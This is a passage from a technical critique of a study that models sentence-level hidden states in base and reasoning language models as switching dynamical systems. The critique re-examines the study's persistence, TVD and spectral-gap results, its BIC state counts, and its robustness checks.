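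- The spectral gap is 1 minus the size of the second-largest eigenvalue of $T$. It measures how quickly the sequence forgets where it started. With a gap of 0.25, the slowest-fading influence of the starting state shrinks by a quarter at each sentence, and with a gap of 0.05 by only a twentieth.

Harrasse and colleagues treat more states, higher persistence, higher TVD and a smaller gap as signs of richer organisation, but these don't have to occur together. A model that settled into one state and stayed there would have high persistence and very little richness. In one of their plots, a trace from the base model Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K does something similar, entering one state early and staying there for a long stretch, while the reasoning model's trace visits several states.

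### Differences between base and reasoning models

The results below for the four model pairs are averaged over the four benchmarks, with the base model before each arrow and the reasoning model after it.

| Model pair | States | Persistence | TVD | Spectral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.20 → 0.10 |
| Qwen, 14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.59 | 0.17 → 0.12 |
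| Qwen, 1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.25 → 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.60 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.61 | 0.14 → 0.11 |

TVD rises substantially in the three distilled pairs and slightly in the 32B pair. In the two smaller Qwen pairs, the number of states rises but persistence barely does, and the reverse is true of the Llama pair. Results on individual benchmarks are more uneven than these averages.

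| Model pair | Benchmark | States | Persistence | TVD | Spectral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | GSM8K | 4.8 → 4.4 | 0.71 → 0.80 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.18 → 0.11 |
| | MATH-500 | 3.0 → 5.2 | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.41 → 0.57 | 0.26 → 0.16 |
| | SVAMP | 5.4 → 4.4 | 0.63 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.22 → 0.08 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 5.2 → 4.6 | 0.70 → 0.86 | 0.53 → 0.64 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| Qwen, 14B | GSM8K | 3.6 → 6.6 | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.52 → 0.62 | 0.07 → 0.08 |
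| | MATH-500 | 3.0 → 3.0 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.39 → 0.42 | 0.28 → 0.27 |
| | SVAMP | 2.4 → 7.4 | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.37 → 0.64 | 0.30 → 0.06 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 3.0 → 6.2 | 0.77 → 0.82 | 0.45 → 0.66 | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | GSM8K | 3.4 → 4.8 | 0.67 → 0.82 | 0.42 → 0.61 | 0.24 → 0.06 |
| | MATH-500 | 2.0 → 5.2 | 0.88 → 0.75 | 0.38 → 0.57 | 0.24 → 0.08 |
| | SVAMP | 3.0 → 4.2 | 0.69 → 0.85 | 0.37 → 0.61 | 0.28 → 0.05 |
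| | MMLU-Pro | 2.0 → 7.0 | 0.89 → 0.76 | 0.39 → 0.64 | 0.22 → 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 5.6 → 6.0 | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.54 → 0.59 | 0.14 → 0.10 |
| | MATH-500 | 3.5 → 4.3 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 0.50 → 0.56 | 0.17 → 0.14 |
| | SVAMP | 5.6 → 5.8 | 0.72 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.09 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 6.3 → 6.4 | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.10 → 0.09 |

TVD rises in all 16 comparisons, and the spectral gap falls in 14. The number of states rises in 12, stays the same in one, and falls in three, all in the Llama pair. Persistence rises in 12 and falls in four.

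Harrasse and colleagues write that more states are "consistently" selected for reasoning models than for their base models. This is true of the two smaller Qwen pairs, apart from the tie on MATH-500. It is false for Llama on three of the four benchmarks, and for the 32B pair, the increases on every benchmark except MATH-500 are smaller than the variation between repeated fits. On GSM8K, for example, the 32B count rises from 5.6 to 6.0, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 1.0.

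The 16 comparisons are also far from independent, because they involve four pairs of models and three of the reasoning models learned from the same teacher. The standard deviations measure how much the result varies across repeated fits, not across fine-tuned models.

### What TVD measures in practice

Harrasse and colleagues base their claim of "more differentiated transition structure" on TVD, the only measure that moves in the same direction every time. TVD hardly measures the order in which states follow one another, though the phrase suggests that this order is more definite.

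Take four states, with a probability of 0.85 of staying in the current one. If the other three states share the remaining 0.15 equally, the row's TVD is 0.60. If all of the 0.15 goes to a single state, so that the model always moves on to the same place, the TVD is still 0.60. In general, as long as staying put is the only move with a probability above $1/K$, a row's TVD is exactly its probability of staying minus $1/K$. Averaged over rows, that gives

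$$\text{TVD} = \text{persistence} - \frac{1}{K}.$$

With the effective number of states as $K$, this formula comes within 0.03 of the published TVD in 31 of the 32 fits in the table above. For Llama it gives averages of 0.48 and 0.60, the same as the measured ones. TVD is thus close to a combination of the first two measures. It rises with persistence, as in Llama on GSM8K, and with the number of states, even if persistence falls, as in the 1.5B Qwen model on MATH-500. The TVD result, which holds in all 16 cases, therefore adds little to the results for the first two measures, which each hold in 12.

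The formula also limits TVD for base models with few states. With two states, it cannot exceed 0.5, however regular the switching. The 1.5B base model uses two states on two of the benchmarks, where its reasoning version uses five and seven, so part of the difference in TVD follows from the numbers of states BIC chose.

The spectral gap does depend on order. With four states and a persistence of 0.8, the gap is about 0.27 if a switch is equally likely to lead to any other state. It drops to 0.10 if the states form a line and the model can only move to a neighbour. The smaller gaps in reasoning models are therefore better evidence than TVD for an orderly progression through a solution. But a single state that the model seldom leaves also produces a small gap. So does a longer line of states, which makes the gap, too, hard to compare between fits with different values of $K$.

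Persistence is easier to interpret when the number of states is fixed. In all four comparisons where persistence falls, the reasoning model uses at least 80% more states than the base model, and splitting activity more finely naturally creates more switches. In one check, the team fits five states to every model, and persistence is then higher in the reasoning model in all 12 comparisons for the three distilled pairs. This supports the title's word "persistent" better than the main results do. But persistence also depends on how many sentences a model writes for each stage of a solution. With the same stages in the same order, it is about 0.67 for a model that writes three sentences per stage and about 0.90 for one that writes ten.

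Harrasse and colleagues give a theoretical reason why persistence depends on $K$. Suppose the activity has $K^*$ states and the analyst fits one more. One possible solution splits a true state into two clones with identical rules. The fit is just as good, but every move from one clone to the other counts as a switch. If the original state has a persistence of 0.9 and the choice between clones is random at each step, each clone has a persistence of 0.45. The team sees a sharp drop in persistence beyond a certain number of states and takes it as a sign that $K$ exceeds $K^*$.

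The theorem proves that such solutions exist, but not that the fitting procedure finds them. Persistence could also fall as the analyst divides a smooth process with no true states into more pieces. The paper claims only that the states would be recoverable under certain conditions, one of which is that the number of states is known in advance. It treats the switching model as an approximation to whatever produces the activations.

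### Whether the states correspond to stages of reasoning

If the states are meaningful, they should correspond to what the model is writing. The team defined reasoning stages such as setting up the problem, planning, retrieving facts, calculating, expressing uncertainty, checking and giving the final answer. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, to assign a stage to every sentence of the GSM8K traces, then examined how each stage's sentences were distributed across the states.

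Self-monitoring matches the states most clearly. In the 1.5B Qwen model, one state contains 78% of the expressions of uncertainty and 68% of the checks. Llama has a similar state, and the 14B Qwen model has one for uncertainty and another for checking. In all three models, giving the final answer also falls mostly into a single state, while planning and setting up the problem are spread more widely across states.

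These percentages need to be compared with how common each state is overall. If a state covers 60% of all sentences, finding 68% of the checks in it is almost no match, so a high percentage shows specialisation only when the state is much rarer among other sentences. Some of the match could also arise because the chat model labels sentences from their words, and an activation at the end of a sentence carries information about the same words. A state full of sentences such as "Wait, let me check" may therefore reflect a kind of sentence as much as a mode of reasoning. That would still be a real regularity, but a reader could find it in the text without looking at activations.

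Harrasse and colleagues restrict this analysis to GSM8K because, they argue, a model's states are consistent across benchmarks. To test that, they trained one CEBRA encoder on GSM8K, froze it and used it to compress the activations from the other three benchmarks. They then fitted a separate four-state model to each benchmark and compared the results, after matching up the states as well as possible. For two transition matrices, the similarity score is

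$$S_T = 1 - \frac{\lVert T_1 - T_2 \rVert_F}{\sqrt{2K}},$$

where the numerator is the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. GSM8K, SVAMP and MMLU-Pro all score at least 0.85 with one another. The average positions of the states, compared by cosine similarity after a rotation, score at least 0.76. Rules fitted on one of these benchmarks also predict activity on the others better than a single linear rule does.

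Two four-state models that both have a persistence of 0.8 have a similarity of 0.88, even if one always moves through its states in a fixed cycle and the other switches at random. A score of 0.85 therefore mostly confirms that persistence is similar across benchmarks, and the successful predictions are more convincing.

MATH-500 matches the other benchmarks less well. The team attributes this to its longer and more complex solutions, which may need more kinds of state. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the case that the states belong to the model regardless of the task. The analysis of reasoning stages also leaves out MATH-500, even though fine-tuning has more room to change how a model reasons there than on the other two mathematics tests.

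### Applying one model's rules to the other

Another test measures how well the rules fitted to a base model also describe its reasoning version, and vice versa. The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the next compressed vector that the rules predict. The test covers the three distilled pairs on GSM8K and SVAMP, at middle layers.

When the team applied a base model's rules to traces from the reasoning model, $R^2$ was on average 25.1% lower than with the reasoning model's own rules. When they applied the reasoning model's rules to the base model's traces, the average loss was 17.4%. The base model's rules had the larger loss in all six cases. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganises a "scaffold" already present in the base model and adds some organisation that the base model's rules don't capture.

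The asymmetry comes from expressing the losses as percentages. When each set of traces is predicted with its own rules, the switching model's average $R^2$ is 0.38 on reasoning traces and 0.55 on base traces. Swapping the rules lowers $R^2$ by 0.097 on reasoning traces and 0.096 on base traces.

| Direction | $R^2$ with own rules | $R^2$ with the other model's rules | Absolute loss | Average relative loss |
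|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rules on reasoning traces | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.097 | 25.1% |
| Reasoning rules on base traces | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.096 | 17.4% |

Relative loss is a legitimate measure, but a conclusion that holds only under that measure is weak. Whichever measure is used, each model's rules still work fairly well on the other's traces, so the two models share much of their dynamics. $R^2$ is lower on reasoning traces in all six cases, which is somewhat at odds with the idea that fine-tuning makes activity more regular. The reason may be that reasoning traces contain more varied sentences, which a small set of linear rules cannot predict as well.

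### Changes during training

To see when the states develop, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 traces written by R1. They used LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The team used GSM8K and MATH-500 to fit the switching model to the base model, to checkpoints at 25%, 50% and 75% of training, and to the finished model.

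The number of states changed mostly in the first quarter of training, when it rose from 5 to 6 on GSM8K and from 2 to 9 on MATH-500. Around the middle of training, the spectral gap was smallest, at 0.065 on GSM8K and 0.078 on MATH-500, and TVD was highest, at about 0.60 and 0.58. Both then moved partway back toward their starting values.

Persistence fell over the run. Harrasse and colleagues suggest it might recover with longer training or with fine-tuning of all the weights. The comparison with R1-Distill-Llama-8B is consistent with this. That model has the same base and learned from the same teacher on about eight times as many examples, and its persistence is higher than the base model's on all four benchmarks. But the increase in the number of states on MATH-500 could explain the fall there just as well. In that case, TVD could rise while persistence fell, as happens in two of the comparisons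 for the 1.5B Qwen model.

The jump from 2 to 9 states also shows that the count is unstable, since no model in the main comparison averages more than 7.4 and R1-Distill-Llama-8B itself uses about 5 on MATH-500. A single run also can't show what changed early in training. A model that imitates R1's traces probably learns early on to match their length and to check its work, and either could produce more states.

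Harrasse and colleagues take this run as evidence that structured dynamics are "not a pre-existing property of the base model". Elsewhere they write that base models already switch between latent states and that fine-tuning amplifies them. The second description fits their data better, because by their measure every base model in the study has at least two states, and the 32B model averages more than five.

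### Why rewards might favour persistence

To support their suggestion that RLVR favours persistence, Harrasse and colleagues imagine a controller that chooses among $K$ strategies at each step, usually preferring the one with the highest expected reward. Suppose that continuing with the current strategy is better than the best alternative by a margin of at least $\gamma$, except in a share $\delta$ of situations. Then the average probability of continuing is at least

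$$\frac{1-\delta}{1 + (K-1)e^{-\gamma/\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ controls how random the choice is. With five strategies and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is 0.36 when the margin equals $\beta$ and 0.75 when it is three times as large. Next-token prediction, they argue, creates no such margin, while a reward for the whole trace does, because coherent strategies succeed more often.

The mathematics is correct but assumes most of what needs explaining. If continuing is usually better, a controller that tends to choose better options will usually continue. RLVR does not appear in the proposition, and only a verbal argument supports the claim that it creates the margin. A reward for correct final answers can equally reinforce giving up a strategy that isn't working. R1-Zero was trained with such a reward, and words expressing second thoughts became much more common during training. It is also unclear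 whether the controller's strategies correspond to the fitted states, which are rules for predicting activations and have no expected reward.

Of the four reasoning models, only QwQ-32B allows a direct test of this argument, because the others learned by imitation. *Compact Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes QwQ-32B's first stage of reinforcement learning, on mathematics and code, which rewarded correct final results but not intermediate steps. The theory is about this kind of reward. But the model card for Qwen's *QwQ-32B* also lists supervised fine-tuning, so even this pair doesn't isolate the effect of rewards.

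Average persistence rises by 0.05 in the QwQ pair and by 0.12 in the distilled Llama pair, and barely changes in the two distilled Qwen pairs, so there is no sign that reinforcement learning produces more persistence. The theory could still be right, because the pairs differ in size and base model as well as in training. A fairer test would fit the switching model to copies of one base model trained on the same problems, some by imitation and some by RLVR, like the copies of Qwen3-14B-Base that Huan and colleagues compared on test scores.

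## What the checks on that fit rule out and leave open

Harrasse and colleagues ran four checks on their result. They kept only problems that both models solved, shuffled the sentences of each trace, retrained the encoder without neighbouring pairs, and varied the constant that the fitting procedure adds to its counts of switches. The finding that reasoning models have higher persistence holds up fairly well. The checks test the finding that they have more states less thoroughly, and none compares base and reasoning traces of equal length.

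### Problems that both models solved

Reasoning models solve more problems than base models, so the measured differences might only reflect how successful solutions differ from failed ones. To rule this out, the team compared traces on GSM8K problems that both models in a pair had solved, fitting five states to each model. It measured persistence and average run length, the average number of consecutive sentences in the same state.

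| Model pair | Problems | Average run | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1,065 | 2.18 → 4.73 | 0.56 → 0.69 |
| Qwen, 14B | 1,116 | 2.86 → 8.65 | 0.71 → 0.90 |

The difference in run length remains when only traces with correct answers are counted, so wrong answers can't fully explain it. They may explain part of it in the 1.5B pair, where the average run rises from 2.16 to 6.12 sentences on unfiltered traces. Filtering removes about a third of that gap if the two analyses used the same settings. In the 14B pair, the gap is slightly larger with the filter than without it.

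Both models in each pair used all five states, so this check supports the claim about persistence but doesn't test the claim about more states. The persistence result also depends on the number of states, $K$. In the main results for the 14B pair on GSM8K, where BIC set $K$, the base model was more persistent (0.81 against 0.75), but when both models had five states, the reasoning model was more persistent.

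The team left out the other benchmarks because it thought there were too few jointly solved problems for a reliable fit. That means 359 problems were too few for the 14B pair on MATH-500. The main comparison on MATH-500 has at most 500 problems per model, so by the same standard it can't be very secure either.

Trace length directly affects the average run length, because a run cannot continue past the end of a trace. Suppose two models both stay in their current state with probability 0.9, but one produces traces of 8 sentences and the other produces traces of 80. A trace of $L$ sentences contains $1 + 0.1(L-1)$ runs on average, so dividing sentences by runs gives an average run of 4.7 sentences for the first model and 9.0 for the second. The second model's runs are almost twice as long, even though both models are equally likely to stay in the same state. Comparing that probability, called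 persistence, avoids this particular problem.

### Shuffled sentences

Shuffling puts the compressed vectors of each trace in random order before the fit. If the states depended only on where the vectors lie and not on their order, shuffling would hardly change the results. In the table, each arrow goes from the value for the original order to the value for the shuffled order. The gain is the increase in $R^2$ over a single linear rule.

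| Model pair | Benchmark | Run, base | Run, reasoning | Gain, base | Gain, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | GSM8K | 2.16 → 1.32 | 6.12 → 2.14 | 0.062 → −0.437 | 0.049 → −0.250 |
| Qwen, 14B | GSM8K | 3.20 → 1.96 | 7.98 → 3.04 | 0.075 → −0.341 | 0.061 → −0.349 |
| Llama, 8B | GSM8K | 6.48 → 4.55 | 7.82 → 3.05 | 0.088 → −0.165 | 0.039 → −0.166 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | MATH-500 | 2.42 → 2.12 | 6.05 → 2.59 | 0.072 → −0.225 | 0.035 → −0.229 |
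| Qwen, 14B | MATH-500 | 2.82 → 1.87 | 3.45 → 1.84 | 0.068 → −0.217 | 0.064 → −0.220 |
| Llama, 8B | MATH-500 | 3.91 → 3.71 | 6.79 → 2.14 | 0.116 → −0.047 | 0.042 → −0.233 |

When the sentences are out of order, the switching model predicts worse than a single linear rule. The gap in run length between base and reasoning models is also smaller than in the original order in all 12 comparisons, including those on SVAMP and MMLU-Pro.

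Runs can be fairly long even in random order if one state is very common. With one state covering 80% of sentences and four others covering 5% each, the average run is about 2.9 sentences. This is probably why shuffling barely shortens the base Llama model's runs on MATH-500, while the reasoning model's runs lose two-thirds of their length. That contrast supports Harrasse and colleagues because it suggests that the reasoning model's runs come from the order of its sentences and the base model's from one dominant state. The contrast doesn't hold on MMLU-Pro, where the gap in run length between the two Llama models is 5.79 sentences in the original order and still 3.84 after shuffling.

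The gains in the original order do not fit well with the claim of richer organization. In all six settings, allowing several states improves prediction more for the base model than for the reasoning model, with average gains of 0.080 and 0.048 respectively. We would expect the opposite if fine-tuning had made activity fall more clearly into separate modes. Reasoning traces are harder to predict in general, so smaller gains alone are not surprising. But if the two sets of fits are comparable, the gains are about 14% of the total $R^2$ that the team reports for GSM8K in its rule-swapping test, for both base and reasoning models. The states therefore seem about equally useful for describing both.

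The shuffling check rules out an explanation based on unordered vectors, but not one based on the order of the text. Neighbouring sentences in almost any coherent text are about related things, so the activations of a model processing a recipe or a news report would probably pass the same check.

### The encoder and the added constant

The team tested whether CEBRA creates the persistence by pulling neighbouring sentences together. They retrained it with positive pairs drawn at random from non-neighbouring sentences of the same trace, then fitted five states to the sentences in their true order. The persistence values below are averages over the 12 comparisons.

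| Positive pairs | Base | Reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring sentences | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Random sentences from one trace | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.20 |

Reasoning models also have higher persistence in all 12 comparisons with random pairs, though the 14B models barely differ on MATH-500 (0.66 against 0.65). The pull between neighbours therefore does not explain the difference between base and reasoning models.

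The encoder, CEBRA, may still account for some of the persistence. It trains on pairs of random sentences from the same trace, which share a problem, so it may learn to represent features that stay constant throughout a trace, such as the topic. A state that tracked the topic would persist without being a mode of reasoning. Harrasse and colleagues' alternative fit with PCA is useful here because PCA uses no pairs. They report that it still separates base from reasoning models, but it also cuts traces into many short-lived states, so it gives weaker support for long-lasting ones.

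The last check varied $\kappa$, the constant that the procedure adds to the count for every possible move between states. Across all 24 fits for the three distilled pairs, setting $\kappa$ to 0, 0.1, 1 or 5 changed the number of states by at most 0.10, TVD by at most 0.0093 and the spectral gap by at most 0.0092. This rules out an effect of $\kappa$ on the comparison, though $\kappa$ was never a likely cause of persistence.

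The result is more useful as a clue to the amount of data in each fit, which Harrasse and colleagues do not report. If a state has $n$ observed moves out of it, the added constant multiplies its TVD by

$$\frac{n}{n + K\kappa}.$$

Suppose a fit has five states and a TVD of 0.6. The average state needs about 1,600 moves, or roughly 8,000 across all five, for $\kappa = 5$ to change TVD by less than 0.0093. This assumes sentences keep their states when $\kappa$ changes. A single trace of 50 sentences would have about ten moves per state, and its TVD would fall by about 70%. The fits must therefore pool many traces, which makes a separate choice of $K$ for each trace unlikely.

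### How longer traces can add states

BIC demands less improvement per sentence from an extra state as the number of pooled sentences, $N$, grows. If the compressed vectors have three numbers each, a fourth state lowers the BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood per sentence by more than

$$\frac{12 \ln N}{N}.$$

Harrasse and colleagues do not give the length of the compressed vectors either, so the table shows the required improvement for three possible lengths.

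| Length of vector | Added parameters | Required at $N$ = 2,000 | Required at $N$ = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 0.046 | 0.006 |
| 8 | 114 | 0.217 | 0.028 |
| 16 | 414 | 0.787 | 0.103 |

Having ten times as many sentences lowers the requirement by a factor of about 7.7, whatever the length of the vectors. A tenfold difference is conceivable on hard problems, since DeepSeek-AI found that R1 wrote about 12 times as many tokens per contest problem as GPT-4o. But the ratio is probably smaller on school arithmetic, and GPT-4o is not a base model.

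If the activity really followed three linear rules, a lower requirement would do little harm, because a fourth rule would have nothing left to explain. But if three rules only approximate something more complicated, a fourth improves the fit by a roughly constant amount per sentence. If that amount is 0.02 and the vectors have three numbers, BIC selects three states from 2,000 sentences and at least four from 20,000. A base model and a reasoning model with identical dynamics could therefore get different numbers of states just because one produces more sentences.

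The published counts fit this explanation only in part. It predicts more states wherever traces are longer, yet the reasoning version of Llama has fewer states than its base on three benchmarks, and QwQ-32B has only slightly more than Qwen2.5-32B. The counts also track benchmark size only loosely. The average over the eight models is 3.6 states on MATH-500 (500 problems), 4.8 on SVAMP (800), 5.1 on MMLU-Pro (4,000) and 4.9 on GSM8K (7,473). The smallest benchmark has the fewest states, but SVAMP has almost as many as GSM8K with about a ninth of the problems. Either some fits did not use all the problems, or the amount of data is one influence among several.

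The reasoning models may not have supplied more sentences, because a base model may keep writing after its answer, for example by inventing another exam question, until it reaches the length limit. Publishing $N$ for each fit would settle this. Testing whether longer traces also explain the reasoning models' higher accuracy requires separate experiments on output length.

### Extra states in approximate models

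Statisticians have studied this problem in hidden Markov models, a simpler relative of the switching dynamical system. These models also have hidden states that switch with certain probabilities, but each state determines the observation rather than how one observation leads to the next. Ecologists use them to infer whether a tracked animal is resting, foraging or travelling.

Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) tested how BIC behaves when a model is slightly wrong in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*. They simulated animal movements with two true states, generated 100 series of 5,000 steps for each scenario, and fitted standard models with two to five states. Every scenario except the benchmark included one feature that the fitted models left out.

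| Ignored feature | Runs in which BIC selected more than two states |
|---|---|
| None (benchmark) | 0% |
| Extreme measurement errors in 0.5% of observations | 70% |
| A heavy-tailed distribution in one state | 100% |
| Switching probabilities that depend on the time of day | 86% |
| Differences between individual animals | 21% |
| Stays in a state that tend towards a typical length | 100% |
| Switching probabilities that depend on the last two states | 98% |
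| Correlated observations within a state | 95% |

Several of these features have likely counterparts in reasoning traces. A standard hidden Markov model assumes that the probability of leaving a state doesn't depend on the time spent in it, but a calculation may typically take four or five sentences. Pooled traces come from different problems, much as pooled tracks come from different animals. The switching dynamical system handles correlation between successive observations better than Pohle and colleagues' models do, because its linear rules allow for it, but it shares their other assumptions.

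Harrasse and colleagues tested whether the current state is enough to predict the next. If it is, multiplying the transition matrix by itself should give the probabilities of moving between states over two sentences. In reasoning models, the observed two-step moves match this prediction much better than in randomly reordered sequences, while the results for base models are more scattered. They also compared statistical models that use only the current state with ones that also use the previous state, and the simpler kind had the better BIC in the large majority of reasoning-model runs.

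These tests can't show that the number of states is right. A process that has a longer memory, or that tends to stay in a state for a typical length of time, can often be written as a Markov chain with more states. Once the fitting procedure has added those states, the labels will pass a test for one-step memory. The labels are also more likely to pass because the procedure that produced them assumed one-step memory.

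More data can make the overcount worse. *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models*, a 2024 study of movement data, reports simulations with three true states in which BIC's success rate halved in two scenarios when the sample grew from 5,000 to 12,000 steps. In one of them, BIC selected an extra state in 53% of the larger samples. One might expect short and long traces to differ in length by more than that.

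With very little data, BIC can instead find too few regimes, even if the model is correct. In one set of simulations in *Are Information criteria good enough to choose the right the number* (2023), BIC found all three true regimes in 49% of series with 250 observations and 96% of series with 500. The fits to model activations probably involve thousands of sentences, so undercounting is less of a worry than overcounting. It would matter for small subsets, such as the jointly solved problems on SVAMP, if base-model solutions are only a few sentences long.

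Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, studied models that divide observations into groups, each with a distribution of an assumed shape, and estimate the number of groups by Bayesian inference. They proved that if the assumed shape is even slightly wrong, the probability assigned to any particular finite number of groups goes to zero as the amount of data grows without limit. In their simulations, the estimated number of groups grew when 1% of the data came from a different distribution. On single-cell gene data from mouse brains, the method found the accepted number of cell types in a sample of 100 cells, but found more types in larger samples of up to 3,008 cells.

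When the groups are only an approximation, their number can depend on how much data the analyst collected. The theorem of Cai and colleagues makes this problem precise, though it does not cover BIC or time-ordered data and gives no definite result for a sample of a given size. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) adds that a "true" number of groups has no meaning if the groups are merely notional, although a fitted number can still help in exploring a dataset. Harrasse and colleagues treat their switching model as an approximation, so "five states" is best understood as a description at a certain level of detail, and two models must be compared at the same level.

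A simple precaution is to check how often each state occurs. In *State-dependent marginal emission factors with autoregressive components* (2026), a study of electricity markets, a three-regime model had a better BIC than a two-regime one, but the third regime covered only 0.8% of the observations. The researchers kept two regimes because the third seemed to capture anomalies rather than a lasting market condition.

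Harrasse and colleagues define an effective number of states that would reveal such cases: $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the states' shares. If two states each cover 49.6% of sentences and a third covers 0.8%, the formula gives 2.08, not 3. However, the published values look like averages of whole numbers, which entropy-based values almost certainly would not. The tables therefore seem to contain the number of states selected by BIC, with rare states counted in full.

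Another easy check would be to repeat the selection with the integrated completed likelihood (ICL), which resembles BIC but also favours states that are clearly distinct from one another. Pohle and colleagues found that, in five of the seven flawed scenarios, ICL selected the correct two states in at least 92% of runs. However, it can merge genuine states whose observations overlap. If ICL also gave reasoning models more states, the result would be more convincing, because ICL is less likely to add states just to improve the fit.

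### TVD with the number of states fixed

The rise in TVD is the most consistent of the main results. When BIC chooses $K$, TVD is close to persistence minus $1/K$. Fitting every model with five states removes the effect of $K$ and shows what else TVD reflects. The figures below are averages over the 12 comparisons for the distilled pairs, using the original CEBRA encoder. The last two columns are calculated from the published values.

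| Model | Persistence | TVD | Persistence − 0.2 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Reasoning | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.61 | Less than 0.01 |

The remainder can be positive only if a model moves from one state to any single other state with a probability above 0.2, or stays in a state with a probability below 0.2. A reasoning model with a persistence of 0.81 has only 0.19 left for all its other moves combined, so usually none of them can exceed 0.2. Its TVD is therefore almost entirely a restatement of its persistence. In base models, TVD exceeds persistence minus 0.2 by a little more, reaching a gap of 0.14 for the 1.5B model on GSM8K. This doesn't mean that base models move between states in a more definite order, because TVD is more sensitive to order when a model switches often.

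A better measure would use only the switches between states. For each state, the analyst would drop the probability of staying, rescale the other probabilities to add up to 1, and measure how predictable the next state is. With four states, the most likely switch would have a probability of 1 if the model always moved to the same next state, and one-third if it chose among the other three at random. TVD can miss this difference. Harrasse and colleagues could compute this measure from the transition matrices they already have, and it would test "more differentiated transition structure" much more directly.

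### Swapping the rules between states

To show that the states are more than arbitrary labels, the team also ran a state-swap ablation. It kept the fitted switching model's linear rules but randomly assigned them to the wrong states, repeating this 50 times. The rules then predicted the next vector considerably worse for every model and benchmark.

The permutation takes place inside the fitted statistical model after the language model has finished writing, so it can't affect the language model's activations or its answer, although Harrasse and colleagues count it among their causal interventions. Their transplantation experiment does intervene on the network, because it alters a base model's activations while the model is writing, and it needs a different kind of assessment.

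The drop in prediction accuracy is also close to guaranteed. The fitting procedure chose each rule to predict the sentences assigned to its state, so applying another state's rule to those sentences will nearly always make the prediction worse. This would happen even if the activity had no discrete states. Suppose a single number $z$ between 0 and 1 always moves to $z^2$, which is a smooth curve. An analyst could approximate it with two straight lines, $0.5z$ for values below 0.5 and $1.5z - 0.5$ for values above. At $z = 0.9$ the true next value is 0.81. The correct line predicts 0.85 and the other predicts 0.45. Swapping the lines makes the prediction much worse, even though the two "states" are parts of one curve. Gupta and Kumar found only weak boundaries between reasoning phases in one of the same models, so the activity may lack discrete states here too.

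The test shows that the rules differ from one another, so the clone states in the team's theorem can't be the full explanation. The size of the drop is harder to compare between models, because a random permutation leaves a given state with its own rule with probability $1/K$, which is one-half for two states and one-fifth for five. Even if the rules were equally distinct, the average drop would be smaller for a base model with two states than for a reasoning model with five, unless the team excluded permutations that leave states with their own rules.

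Harrasse and colleagues interpret the larger drop in late layers as a sign that policy structure consolidates with depth. But they avoid the last layers because activations there mostly reflect the next token, so the drop could instead reflect different kinds of next-token prediction, which could have very different rules without being problem-solving strategies. The main results for the three distilled pairs also come from final layers. Repeating that comparison at the recommended middle layers, with a fixed number of states, would make it easier to interpret.

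### Separating trace length, text and weights

The team can easily test how sample size affects the number of states, using activations it has already recorded. For each pair of base and reasoning models, it would cut the traces into windows of, say, ten sentences and draw the same number from each model. Fitting the switching model to 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and more sentences from each would show how the selected number of states grows with the data. If both models have the same number of states at each sample size, the original difference came from the amount of text. If the reasoning model has more states at every size, sample size cannot be the reason.

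Matching the number of sentences would still leave differences in writing style, such as how many sentences a model writes for each stage of a solution. Both models need to process the same text to separate these differences from a change in the weights.

A crossed design does that by having each model in a pair process its own traces and its partner's, which would give four sets of activations. Any language model can process another's traces, because computing activations requires only a text, and the analyst can record them at the same sentence endings. The experiments so far provide two of the four sets. The figures are the average persistence with five states and neighbouring pairs.

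| Activations from | Text by the base model | Text by the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.66 | Not measured |
| Reasoning model | Not measured | 0.81 |

The text would account for the difference if the base model's persistence rose to about 0.81 on the reasoning model's text, and the weights would account for it if persistence stayed near 0.66. An intermediate value would roughly divide the difference between the two, and the reasoning model's result on the base model's text would show whether the division is the same in the other direction. The design would also remove the length problem, because the number of sentences, the trace lengths and the time spent on each stage would be identical within each column.

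Harrasse and colleagues applied one model's fitted rules to the other's traces. Each set of activations came from a model processing its own text, so this test can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the weights.

There is some reason to expect base models to show part of the same structure. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, identified a direction in the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B that causes backtracking when added to the activations of R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The base model therefore contains something that the distilled model uses to backtrack. This result does not establish whether the base model would move through the same sequence of states when processing a trace full of backtracking, which the crossed design would measure.

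If a result favoured the text as the explanation for the states, they would be a by-product of processing a certain kind of text. Fine-tuning must still have changed the model's weights, because they determine what it writes and it now writes differently.

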